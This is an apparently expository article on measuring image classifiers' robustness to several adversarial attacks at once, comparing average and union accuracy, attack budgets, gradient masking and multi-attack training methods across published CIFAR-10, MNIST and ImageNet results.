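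The strongest argument applies when the defender knows how often each attack will occur. Let w₁ to wₙ be the shares of attacked inputs that come from each attack, adding up to 1, and a₁ to aₙ the model's accuracies under them. Then

expected accuracy = w₁a₁ + ... + wₙaₙ

This weighted average estimates the share of attacked inputs that the model will get right, which is what the defender wants to know. The worst single-attack accuracy and the union accuracy would both be too pessimistic here, because they apply to attackers who choose their attacks better than these attackers do. The plain average is the special case in which all attacks are equally common.

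For Models A and B, let w be the share of attacks that resemble PGD. A's expected accuracy is 70w + 30(1 − w) and B's is 55w + 48(1 − w). They are equal when w is about 54.5%. The plain average sets w at 50%, which puts B slightly ahead. Adding the near-copy of PGD raises w to 66.7%, which puts A ahead. The new average therefore assumes, without support, that two thirds of all attacks resemble PGD.

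### Evidence for the weights

Records of past attacks on a deployed system are the obvious source of weights, but they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose a log lists 80 PGD attacks and 20 StAdv attacks. With weights of 80% and 20%, Model A has an expected accuracy of 62.0% and Model B 53.6%. If the monitoring catches 80% of PGD attacks but only 10% of StAdv attacks, there were actually about 100 PGD attacks and 200 StAdv attacks. The corrected weights are one third and two thirds, which give Model B the higher expected accuracy, at 50.3% compared with 43.3% for Model A. A defender therefore needs both the log and an estimate of the detection rate for each attack.

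The test images must also resemble the ones that people attack. If attackers mostly alter stop signs, a classifier's accuracy on altered photographs of all road signs may be a poor guide, even if the defender knows exactly how often each attack occurs. If errors under one attack do more harm, the defender can multiply each attack's frequency by the harm an error causes, but the result is an expected loss and no longer an accuracy.

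Past frequencies also have to stay valid after the defender installs the new model, and this is where security differs most from ordinary reliability. Weather records can supply weights for natural fog and snow because the weather doesn't react to a classifier, but attackers may. A defender who trusts the uncorrected log and installs Model A expects an accuracy of 62%, but if the attackers discover that StAdv works better and all switch to it, accuracy falls to 30%. With Model B, accuracy could fall no lower than 48%, as long as each attacker sticks to one attack. Fixed weights are easier to justify when attackers can't see how the model responds or have no time to try alternatives.

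Weighting all attacks equally also needs a justification. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that averaging over a benchmark's tasks implies that their metrics are homogeneous. Robust accuracies share a unit, but a point may be much harder to gain under one attack than under another. Some evaluations normalise the scores for difficulty before averaging them.

When there is no evidence of how often each attack occurs, researchers can report how much a ranking depends on the weights. If one model is more accurate than another under every attack in the suite, it has the higher average whatever the weights. If each model is more accurate under at least one attack, the ranking depends on the weights, and readers can compare the break-even point, such as the 54.5% for Models A and B, with their own beliefs about the attackers to decide which model they prefer. A model's lowest possible average is its accuracy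 under the worst single attack, which results from putting all the weight on that attack.

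## What does union accuracy hide?

If a model fails completely against one attack, its union accuracy is zero, however well it does against the others. Readers can see the failure, but not which attack caused it or how well the model does against the rest. In the invented scores below, each model's failures are nested, so its union accuracy equals the lowest score in its column.

| Attack | Model C | Model D |
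|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 70% | 20% |
| StAdv | 65% | 15% |
| ReColor | 60% | 12% |
| l1 | 5% | 6% |
| Union | 5% | 6% |

Model D ranks first by union accuracy, by one point, although Model C is at least 48 points ahead under the other three attacks. The ranking does little harm if attackers can use the l1 attack, because both models are then nearly useless. But it misleads a defender whose attackers can't use that attack, and a developer deciding which model is worth repairing.

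Croce and Hein took five CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had trained on l-infinity attacks and fine-tuned each with E-AT for three passes through the training data.

| l-infinity | l1 | Union | Union after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| 56.6% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 46.2% |
| 59.1% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 48.7% |
| 62.9% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 50.1% |
| 65.6% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 51.2% |

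Before fine-tuning, the union accuracy equals the l1 accuracy in every row. With 1,000 test images, the difference between 8.5% and 8.1% is four images. After fine-tuning, the union accuracies are in the same order as the l-infinity column, so that column was a better guide to the fine-tuned models than the original union accuracy. The networks also differ in size and training data, which may explain part of the pattern.

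Printing a column for each attack solves most of this problem. The columns still don't show how many images are broken by only one attack, but researchers can work this out by leaving out each attack in turn and recalculating the union accuracy. In the earlier ten-image table, the union accuracy is 30%. It rises to 50% when ReColor is left out, and to 40% when either StAdv or the l-infinity attack is left out on its own. So of the seven errors, two are due to ReColor alone, one to StAdv alone and one to the l-infinity attack alone, while at least two attacks break each of the other three images. Leaving out the l1 attack raises Model C's union accuracy from 5% to 60%, but Model D's only from 6% to 12%.

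This check fails when a suite contains near-copies of an attack. If two l1 attacks break the same images, leaving out either one doesn't change union accuracy, so both look harmless. Researchers then have to leave out all the l1 attacks together to see their effect.

### Scores near zero

A model's union accuracy can't exceed its accuracy against the worst single attack, so one attack that is very damaging to every model can hide large differences in their robustness to other attacks. If no model scores above 5% against that attack, their union accuracies differ by at most five points, even if their other scores are 50 points apart. If every model scores 0% against it, their union accuracies are all 0%.

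Two classifiers that Croce and Hein tested on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, had accuracies of 29.8% and 36.7% under l-infinity attacks. Both scored 0.0% under l1 attacks and therefore 0.0% on the union. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's l1-trained model had 78.5% accuracy under l1 attacks and 50.6% under l2 attacks. Its union accuracy was still 0.0%, the same as an undefended model's, because l-infinity attacks succeeded on every image. Training had achieved something, since the trained model's average accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 7.0% for the undefended one.

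A large suite of attacks can push union accuracy close to zero even if no single attack does. One of Croce and Hein's l-infinity-trained networks scored between 5.1% and 59.4% under the eight dissimilar attacks described earlier. Its average accuracy was 30.5% and its union accuracy was 2.0%.

Smaller budgets bring the scores back into a range where they can differ. Croce and Hein chose an l2 budget of 2 for ImageNet because robust accuracy at that budget was still around 40%. Researchers therefore set budgets to get informative results, as well as to reflect which changes people would overlook.

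### Budgets that don't match

A single large budget can determine the union accuracy of every model in a comparison. For example, DEEPSEC's l-infinity budget of 0.5 allows an attack to turn any image solid grey. A classifier gives the grey image one label, which is wrong for nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so no model's strict union accuracy can exceed 10% once the suite includes this budget.

Less extreme choices also make published figures hard to compare. The table shows three CIFAR-10 results and their budgets. The "max" strategy, from Tramèr and Boneh, trains on the most damaging version of each image.

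| Model | l-infinity budget | l2 budget | l1 budget | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" strategy | 4/255 | not tested | 2000/255 (about 7.8) | 61.1% |
| MSD | 0.03 (about 7.7/255) | 0.5 | 12 | 47.0% |
| E-AT, fine-tuned | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 42.2% |

The "max" strategy's union accuracy is 14 points higher than MSD's in the last column, but the two were tested with different attack budgets. The attacker in the first row may change each value only about half as much, or flip seven values from one end of the scale to the other instead of twelve. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also reports an MSD model trained and tested at the first row's budgets, with a union accuracy of 63.2%. The budgets don't explain the whole rise from 47.0%, because the second MSD model also used a network with four times as many parameters and was tested less thoroughly.

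The budgets also determine which norm looks hardest. Croce and Hein found that l-infinity was hardest on CIFAR-10 and l1 was hardest on ImageNet, where they used budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity and 255 for l1. Relative to picture size, that l1 budget is smaller than the 12 used on CIFAR-10. ImageNet classifiers usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with about 150,000 values, so an attacker can flip 0.17% of them, compared with 0.39% of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

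Plotting accuracy over a range of budgets avoids relying on a single arbitrary one. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attacks succeed on every image. The curve can then also be used to check the attack, because a larger budget should never make it less successful, and a very large budget should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

A single curve is not enough for union accuracy, because each norm has its own budget. Researchers can multiply all the budgets by the same factor and plot union accuracy against that factor, but they still have to choose the ratio between the budgets. Croce and Hein's l1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 382.5 times their l-infinity budget, while Tramèr and Boneh use a ratio of 500. At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the first ratio gives an l1 budget of 6 and the second gives about 7.8, so scaling one pair of budgets never produces the other.

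### Thorough tests give lower scores

An extra attack can lower union accuracy but never raise it. Researchers who test their defence more thoroughly than their rivals test theirs will therefore tend to report a lower number, while weak attacks can leave the score far too high.

The MSD model for MNIST has two published union accuracies at the same budgets. The MSD group measured 58.4% with its main suite of attacks, most of which it restarted ten times from random points. It measured 65.2% with a smaller suite and no restarts, a setup meant to reproduce Tramèr and Boneh's test. The group reports that using up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across all its models.

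The group warned that Tramèr and Boneh's results might also be too high, because their paper didn't mention restarts. The current version lists 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, for PGD and for SLIDE, an l1 version of PGD that changes many values per step. So in the comparison at matching budgets, MSD scored 63.2% on a test without restarts, while the "max" strategy scored 61.1% on a test with 20. MSD's two-point lead is therefore weak evidence. The warning may still apply to the attacks that don't follow the gradient, for which Tramèr and Boneh list no restarts. On MNIST, those attacks turned out to matter most.

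### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh found gradient masking in an MNIST model trained with the "max" strategy. The model kept at least 70.0% accuracy under each of five gradient-based attacks, but its union accuracy was 52.4% once they included three attacks that use only the model's answers. Part of the drop from 70% comes from counting all the attacks together, and part comes from gradient masking. Their "avg" model had a union accuracy of 49.9%.

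The cause is easiest to see in their model trained on l-infinity attacks alone. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1 (ink), and the l-infinity budget was 0.3. The first layer of the network had learned filters of the form

z = max(0, α(x − 0.3))

where x is a pixel's value and α a positive constant. The output is zero for every value up to 0.3. An l-infinity attack can't raise a background pixel above 0.3, so these filters ignore everything it does to the background. This is a real defence against l-infinity attacks.

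An l1 or l2 attack can change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, enough to switch the filters on. But while a pixel is at 0, a small change to it doesn't affect the filter's output, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore can't find which pixels to raise, even though raising the right ones would fool the model.

The Boundary Attack avoids the problem. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the model wrong. The l-infinity-trained model had an accuracy of 78.1% under l2 PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack with the same l2 budget. The model trained on l2 attacks scored 74.7% under PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. PGD alone would have made the l-infinity-trained model seem more robust to l2 attacks than the model trained on them.

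In a similar case on CIFAR-10, the MSD group trained a model on l1 PGD. Its accuracy was 69.1% under that attack but 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack, another method that ignores gradients.

Gradient-free attacks are no substitute for gradient attacks. Under the l-infinity budget on MNIST, the gradient-free attack that Tramèr and Boneh used left the "max" model with 98.5% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to 71.7%. Carlini's group advises running both kinds and comparing them image by image. If a model has useful gradients, the gradient-free attack should break very few images that the gradient attack doesn't. For the l-infinity-trained MNIST model under l2 attacks, the accuracies imply that at least 64% of the images were broken only by the gradient-free attack. The union accuracy correctly counts all of these as errors, but it doesn't show that PGD malfunctioned. A suite containing only gradient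 attacks would have given no warning of the failure.

Carlini and colleagues therefore consider a fixed suite insufficient and ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. An evaluator who knew about the threshold at 0.3 could, for example, start an l1 attack with some background pixels already above it, where the gradient is no longer zero. The l1 budget of 10 is enough to raise about 33 pixels that far.

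### Testing the attacks

A union accuracy is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it, so researchers have begun to benchmark the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this called AttackBench and uses it to compare 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries to the network, counting both predictions and gradient calculations, so that an attack can't score higher by running longer. It keeps the smallest successful change each attack finds for each image, and plots the network's accuracy under that attack at every perturbation budget. It then draws a combined curve for the network, showing the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. The closer an attack's own curve is to the combined curve, the higher its optimality score, which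 is 100% if the two match everywhere. An attack's overall score is its mean score over the networks.

APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, was among the best attacks, as was DDN, an l2 attack that the MSD group had found missing from Tramèr and Boneh's suite. But on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the loss that the attack maximises. Two papers could therefore report different union accuracies for the same model, even under attacks with the same name and budget.

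A high optimality score means that an attack is close to the best in the pool, which may not be close to the best possible. All the attacks in AttackBench use gradients, so on a model that masks its gradients, the whole pool could miss the same adversarial examples and the scores would still look good. AttackBench can help an evaluator pick strong standard attacks, but it can't replace gradient-free and adaptive attacks.

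### Combined attacks

Even with perfect attacks, union accuracy would leave a gap, because it assumes that the attacker uses only one kind of change on each image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an "affine adversary", which mixes two kinds, using a share β of the budget for the first and 1 − β for the second. At β = 0.5, for example, the attacker could add l-infinity noise of half the usual size to an image and rotate it by up to half the usual angle.

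For a linear classifier and two norm budgets, mixing gains nothing. Such a classifier adds up the pixel values with fixed weights, adds a constant and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. An attack succeeds if it pushes this sum past zero. Let m₁ be the largest push that the full first budget allows and m₂ the largest push from the second. Half the budget gives half the push, and the two pushes add up, so

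largest mixed push = βm₁ + (1 − β)m₂ ≤ max(m₁, m₂)

Suppose one attack can shift a linear model's score by 3 and another can shift it by 5. Splitting the perturbation budget evenly between them shifts the score by 4, so the attacker does better using only the second attack. A linear model that withstands each attack separately therefore withstands every mixture of them.

Croce and Hein use the same property to show how much the mixtures add. With their CIFAR-10 budgets for l1 and l-infinity, the two perturbation sets together contain every change with an l2 size up to about 0.22. Including all the mixtures raises this limit to about 0.62, which is more than the usual l2 budget of 0.5. A linear classifier that resists l1 and l-infinity attacks at these budgets therefore also resists l2 attacks at the usual budget. Something similar seems to hold for neural networks, although they are not linear.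 An E-AT model, which never trains on l2 attacks, had 66.4% accuracy under them, compared with 68.7% for a model trained only on l2 attacks.

Rotations and shifts behave differently, because half of the budget can do much more than half of the damage. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, a shift can swap the strong feature with any of N weak ones, and the attacker picks the most damaging swap. Suppose N is 49, the number of positions within three pixels in each direction. The lowest of 49 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.24 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of half as many is still about 1.95 below. Halving the shift therefore weakens it only a little, and the attacker can use the other half of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for linear classifiers in this task that give the strong feature the most weight, the mixture is strictly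 stronger than the union.

They then attacked their "max" models with mixtures of perturbations. To combine noise with rotation, they tried random rotations and shifts of reduced size, ran an l-infinity attack on each with the remaining budget, and kept the result that was worst for the model.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Union | With mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity and l1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
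| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | l-infinity and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Tramèr and Boneh interpret the first row as consistent with the linear case. The 3.1-point drop is small, and some of it may come from the additional search. The small drop doesn't prove that networks are safe from mixed noise, since the same paper describes a setting in which a non-linear classifier can withstand l-infinity and l1 attacks separately but no classifier can withstand their mixtures. The drops with rotation are three to seven times as large, even though the attacker had to split one budget. An attacker who could use both budgets in full would be at least as strong.

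An evaluator can add mixtures to the suite as separate attacks, each with its own column. The number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four attacks to 66 for twelve, so testing them all is rarely practical. Based on the results above, a reasonable start is to test pairs that combine noise with a geometric change, especially if the model was trained on the two only separately.

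## When do the two metrics rank defences differently?

Average and union accuracy rank two models differently when the model with the higher average also has a wider gap between its average and union accuracy, and the difference in gaps is larger than its lead. If Model X leads Model Y by 2 points on average, Y has the higher union accuracy when X's gap is more than 2 points wider than Y's. A gap can widen because of poor balance, when a model is much weaker against one attack than against the rest, or poor overlap, when the attacks fool the model on different images. The training method affects both, even if the defender knows every attack in advance.

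Average and union accuracy can rank defences differently because gains against one attack often come with losses against another. The two metrics would seldom disagree if better training improved a model against every attack on every image.

### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, with its one strong feature and many weak ones, is simple enough to prove how severe this conflict can be. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

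x₀ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₁ to x_d = independent draws from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

The strong feature is x₀, and the constant α determines how reliable the sum of the weak features is. With an l-infinity budget of 2η and an l1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average error rate of at least 1/2.

This is because the two attacks can give inputs from opposite classes exactly the same distribution. The l-infinity attacker can lower every weak feature of a class +1 input by 2η. The weak features then have mean −η, while the strong feature is still +1 with probability p. The l1 attacker can use its whole budget to reverse the strong feature of a class −1 input. That feature is then +1 with probability p, and the weak features still have mean −η.

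Suppose a classifier answers +1 on a share q of such inputs. Its error rates are 1 − q on those from class +1 and q on those from class −1, which add up to 1 for any q. The same argument works with the classes swapped. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 1, so their average is at least 1/2.

Therefore, neither the average nor the union accuracy can exceed 50%, but the two can differ greatly. The table shows three classifiers for d = 3,072, α = 3 and p = 0.95.

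| Classifier | l-infinity | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| Sums the weak features | 0.1% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Always answers +1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The last classifier ignores its input. It ties for first place on average accuracy, and it wins easily on union accuracy because both attacks "break" the same inputs, all those from class −1.

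Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar bound for l-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts. The average error rate is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of positions to which the attacker can move the strong feature. A classifier that ignores all N positions is unaffected by the shifts, but it then depends on the weak features, which l-infinity noise can reverse.

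The conflict is milder on real images. In their experiments, a model trained against several attacks was usually 5 to 10 points less accurate than models trained against each attack separately. Their best MNIST model for l-infinity noise and rotations had an average accuracy of 87.6% and a union accuracy of 83.8%. A model that matched the separately trained models on both attacks could have reached 93.0% and 91.4%.

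### Five ways to train

Write L∞, L2 and L1 for the loss on an image after the strongest attack found in each norm. Tramèr and Boneh's two strategies, which later papers call MAX and AVG, minimise

MAX: E [ max(L∞, L2, L1) ]

AVG: E [ L∞ + L2 + L1 ]

Here E is the average over training images. Dividing the AVG loss by three would make it a mean without changing which parameters are best. MAX corresponds to union accuracy and AVG to average accuracy. Croce and Hein explain that AVG is meant to avoid wasting attacks the training program has already computed, especially when their losses are so close that choosing the largest is almost arbitrary.

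The AVG and MAX losses differ in how they treat attacks that succeed on the same image. Suppose there are two images and two attacks, and the loss is 2 when an attack succeeds and 0.1 when it does not. Both attacks succeed against the first model on one image, and neither does on the other. Against the second model, one attack succeeds on each image. The AVG loss is 1.05 for both models, so it does not distinguish between them. The MAX loss is 1.05 for the first model and 2 for the second.

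Multi steepest descent (MSD) chooses between norms at every step of the attack instead of at the end. It calculates the gradient once and tries three steps: an equal-sized step on every value for l-infinity, a step along the gradient for l2, and a step on only the values with the largest gradients for l1. It keeps whichever raises the loss most and repeats from there.

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch of images and runs only that attack. If all norms are equally likely, the expected loss is the AVG loss divided by three. SAT therefore serves the same goal as AVG with more noise and much less computation, so the two should get similar scores.

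Croce and Hein's E-AT, short for extreme norm adversarial training, also runs one attack per batch but leaves out l2, since robustness to l1 and l-infinity changes tends to bring l2 robustness with it. For fine-tuning, it favours the norm that currently causes more errors:

probability of choosing l1 = err₁ / (err₁ + err∞)

The program estimates both error rates from recent training batches. For a model with 7.7% accuracy under l1 attacks and 48.1% under l-infinity attacks, the formula would assign 64% of the batches to l1. When the accuracies are 48.7% and 44.3%, that share falls to 48%. This is meant to raise the union accuracy, which depends mostly on the worst norm.

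Croce and Hein also counted how often MAX selected each norm during training. The l-infinity attack produced the highest loss most often, the l1 attack three to four times less often, and the l2 attack almost never. The steps that MSD selected followed the same pattern. Both methods therefore train mostly on the norm that limits union accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Three norms on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein compared the five methods by fine-tuning a small network, already trained on l-infinity attacks, with each method for three epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated this with five random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. The figures are percentages, and ± marks the standard deviation over the seeds.

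| Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 53.7 ± 0.3 | 42.2 ± 0.8 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 53.0 ± 0.4 | 42.6 ± 0.2 |
| SAT | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 53.0 ± 0.2 | 41.0 ± 0.3 |
| AVG | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 52.9 ± 0.4 | 40.6 ± 0.4 |
| MAX | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 52.8 ± 0.3 | 42.2 ± 0.6 |

E-AT has the highest average accuracy and MSD the highest union accuracy. MAX comes last on average but ties for second place on the union. However, the differences are small. Averages range from 52.8% to 53.7%, and unions from 40.6% to 42.6%.

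Union accuracy mostly follows the l-infinity column, because that norm is the hardest for all five models and the other two norms lower union accuracy by only another 2 to 3 points. The l-infinity score counts for just a third of the average (AVG), so a strong l2 score can make up for a weak l-infinity score.

This effect is much clearer in the next table, where the starting network was trained on l1 attacks. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 60.3% under l1 attacks and 22.0% under l-infinity attacks.

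| Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 40.5 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 54.6 ± 0.2 | 40.3 ± 0.3 |
| E-AT, equal sampling | 39.8 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 54.6 ± 0.2 | 39.6 ± 0.5 |
| AVG | 38.7 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 54.2 ± 0.2 | 38.5 ± 0.5 |
| MAX | 42.7 | 66.8 | 48.1 | 52.5 ± 0.3 | 41.5 ± 0.4 |

AVG scores 1.7 points higher than MAX on average accuracy but 3.0 points lower on union accuracy. Its average is higher because it preserves more of the network's original l1 robustness, 55.6% against 48.1%. But the AVG model's union accuracy is almost the same as its l-infinity accuracy, so the extra l1 robustness adds little to it. MAX trades l1 accuracy for 4 more points under l-infinity attacks.

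The two versions of E-AT show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Sampling the weaker norm more often, rather than both norms equally, left average accuracy at 54.6% and raised union accuracy by 0.7 points.

One training method can beat another on both metrics. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned two ImageNet networks with SAT and E-AT, E-AT had higher union accuracy on both networks, by 2.3 and 2.0 points, and higher average accuracy, by 2.0 and 0.8 points (calculated from the accuracies in each norm). E-AT's main improvement was in l1 accuracy, which counted towards union accuracy as well as the average because l1 was the hardest norm for these networks.

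### Four dissimilar attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, used a more varied suite of l2, StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor attacks. They trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch on all four attacks with MAX, AVG and random sampling. They also tested a sequential method that trains a model on l2 attacks first, then fine-tunes it as each further attack is added, with a penalty that limits how much attacks can change the model's output scores. By the end, this model has also trained on all four attacks.

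| Training | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 57.62% | 52.30% | 41.69% | 65.10% | 54.18% | 37.44% |
| AVG | 68.55% | 39.55% | 41.97% | 67.93% | 54.50% | 30.39% |
| Random sampling | 65.87% | 47.82% | 35.04% | 68.35% | 54.27% | 30.76% |
| Regularised sequential | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 58.85% | 34.92% |

The sequential method has the highest average accuracy by more than 4 points, and the other three defences are practically tied. MAX has the highest union accuracy, 2.5 points ahead of the sequential method and about 7 ahead of the other two.

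AVG and random sampling have nearly the same average and union accuracy, as their shared expected loss would suggest, but they fall behind MAX for different reasons. Random sampling's accuracy is uneven across attacks. Its lowest accuracy, 35.0% under l-infinity attacks, is 6.7 points below MAX's lowest. This gap accounts for its entire deficit in union accuracy, because each model's union accuracy is 4.3 points below its lowest accuracy.

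Most of AVG's deficit comes from how its failures under different attacks overlap. Its lowest accuracy, 39.6% under StAdv, is only 2.1 points below MAX's lowest, but its union accuracy is another 9.2 points lower because the model withstands StAdv on some images and fails against another attack. The AVG loss is reduced when the model withstands some of the attacks on an image, while the MAX loss depends only on the most damaging attack.

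The sequential method, by contrast, is badly balanced, with accuracies ranging from 36.4% to 72.4%. But its failures are almost perfectly nested, so its union accuracy is only 1.5 points below its l-infinity accuracy. Its high average comes from the other three attacks, and it would have to improve under l-infinity attacks to overtake MAX on union accuracy.

### Training for the average barely improves the average

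AVG gains little average accuracy over MAX, even though it minimises the average loss and has lower union accuracy. The table shows how many points AVG's scores are above (+) or below (−) MAX's. The first five rows come from Croce and Hein, who used three norms, and the last three from Dai and colleagues, who used the four dissimilar attacks. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

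| Setting | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned from l-infinity model | +0.1 | −1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned from l2 model | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned from l1 model | +1.7 | −3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small network from scratch | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network from scratch | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, four attacks | +0.3 | −7.1 |
| CIFAR-100, four attacks | +0.5 | −4.7 |
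| ImageNette, four attacks | −1.4 | −7.4 |

With four attacks on CIFAR-10, AVG does better than MAX by 10.9 points under l2, 2.8 under ReColor and 0.3 under l-infinity, but worse by 12.8 under StAdv. These differences almost cancel out in average accuracy, but not in union accuracy.

Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest another reason. Their CIFAR-10 models reached 100% training accuracy with both strategies, which they see as a possible sign of memorisation. A model that withstands every attack on every training image has perfect average and union accuracy on those images. Differences on test images then depend on how well the robustness generalises, which neither loss controls directly.

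They also found that AVG training had not reached the highest possible average accuracy. Their rotation attack fills the corners of a rotated image with black pixels, so a program could send images with black corners to a rotation specialist and all others to an l-infinity specialist. If this combination matched each specialist's accuracy on its own attack, its average accuracy would be about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for AVG training. Its union accuracy could be anywhere from 53.6% to 71.0%, depending on how often the two specialists fail on the same images.

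The choice of checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that researchers test, may account for some of the union gap in the last three rows. Dai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average accuracy for AVG and the one with the best union accuracy for MAX. A defender could train with AVG but select the checkpoint by union accuracy, which might narrow the gap.

### When is a reversal real?

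A reversal consists of two differences in opposite directions, and both have to be larger than the noise. One source of noise is the choice of test images. If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At an accuracy of 42%, the standard error is about 0.5 points with 10,000 images, the size of the full CIFAR-10 test set, and about 1.6 points with 1,000. Roughly 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a reported 42% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 45%.

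Averaging over attacks reduces this error only a little. Three attacks on 1,000 images produce 3,000 results, but these are not independent because the failures overlap. For an E-AT model with the accuracies in the first table, the standard error of the average would be about 1.4 points if the failures were fully nested. Treating the 3,000 results as independent would understate it as 0.9 points.

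Random seeds add variation even when the test images stay the same. In the five-seed comparison, MSD has a union accuracy of 42.6 ± 0.2 and E-AT 42.2 ± 0.8. Dividing each standard deviation by √5 and combining the results gives a standard error of about 0.37 points for the difference in means. MSD's lead of 0.4 points is about one standard error. With so few runs, its 95% interval extends from roughly −0.6 to 1.4, so the data don't establish which method has the higher union accuracy. E-AT's lead of 0.7 points in average accuracy is better supported, at about three standard errors.

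The reversal between AVG and MAX on the l1-trained network is much better supported. AVG's lead in average accuracy and MAX's lead in union accuracy are each about ten times their standard error over seeds, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain either.

Dai and colleagues give no error bars, so readers have to estimate the noise from other work. When Croce and Hein trained models from scratch with these methods, the standard deviation of union accuracy over seeds was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. If the standard deviation for a single run is about 1 point, it is about 1.4 points for the difference between two runs. MAX's lead of 7 points over AVG is then far outside the noise, its lead of 2.5 points over the sequential method is probably real, and AVG's lead of 0.3 points in average accuracy is within the noise.

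Their CIFAR-100 results happen to provide a check on the rankings, because they list the scores for training on all four attacks at once twice, beside two different orders of the sequential method. Order doesn't matter when a model trains on all the attacks together, but the scores differ, apparently because they come from separate runs. MAX has an average accuracy of 29.78% in one list and 30.68% in the other, while AVG has 30.25% and 30.42%, so AVG has the higher average in the first list and MAX in the second. MAX has the higher union accuracy in both, by 4.7 points in one list and 4.6 in the other.

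### Comparing models on the same images

Researchers can detect smaller differences if they test both models on the same images and compare the results image by image. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, tell nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. If b is the share of images that only Model X gets right and c the share that only Model Y gets right, the difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

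√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Suppose X leads Y by 2 points on the same 1,000 images. If only X is right on 60 images and only Y is right on 40, the standard error is 1.0 points, so the lead is about two standard errors. If those counts are 25 and 5, the lead is the same but the standard error is only 0.54 points, so the evidence is much stronger. Testing X and Y on separate samples of 1,000 images each would give a standard error of about 2.2 points at accuracies near 42%, which is larger than the lead.

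For union accuracy, a model counts as right on an image only if it is right under every attack. For the average, researchers take each image, subtract the share of attacks that Y withstands from the share that X withstands, and calculate the standard error from those differences. Both calculations need results for each image, which the published tables don't include. They also treat the two models as fixed, so comparing training methods still requires training runs with several seeds.

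Scores measured on the same images aren't comparable if the attacks differ in strength. The MSD group reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for its CIFAR-10 model, but Croce and Hein measured 41.4% for the original model at the same budgets with stronger attacks. The model's average accuracy fell from 55.1% to 51.4%. The MSD group's figures would put it ahead, on both metrics, of all five methods that Croce and Hein trained from scratch on the same type of network. Under Croce and Hein's attacks, it comes last on average accuracy but still beats SAT and AVG on union accuracy. The stronger attacks lowered its union accuracy by 5.6 points, more than the 3.9-point gap between the best and worst of the five methods.

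### The same methods on other datasets

A difference well outside the noise may still apply only to one dataset or training setup. The sequential method's lead in average accuracy over training from scratch did not hold when Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNette and CIFAR-100. The table shows average accuracy followed by union accuracy for MAX and for the sequential method with two starting attacks. The MAX scores for CIFAR-100 are those listed beside the l2-first order.

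| Dataset | MAX | Sequential, l2 first | Sequential, l-infinity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.2% / 37.4% | 58.9% / 34.9% | 57.1% / 38.2% |
| ImageNette | 70.9% / 55.3% | 66.2% / 42.6% | 68.3% / 52.0% |
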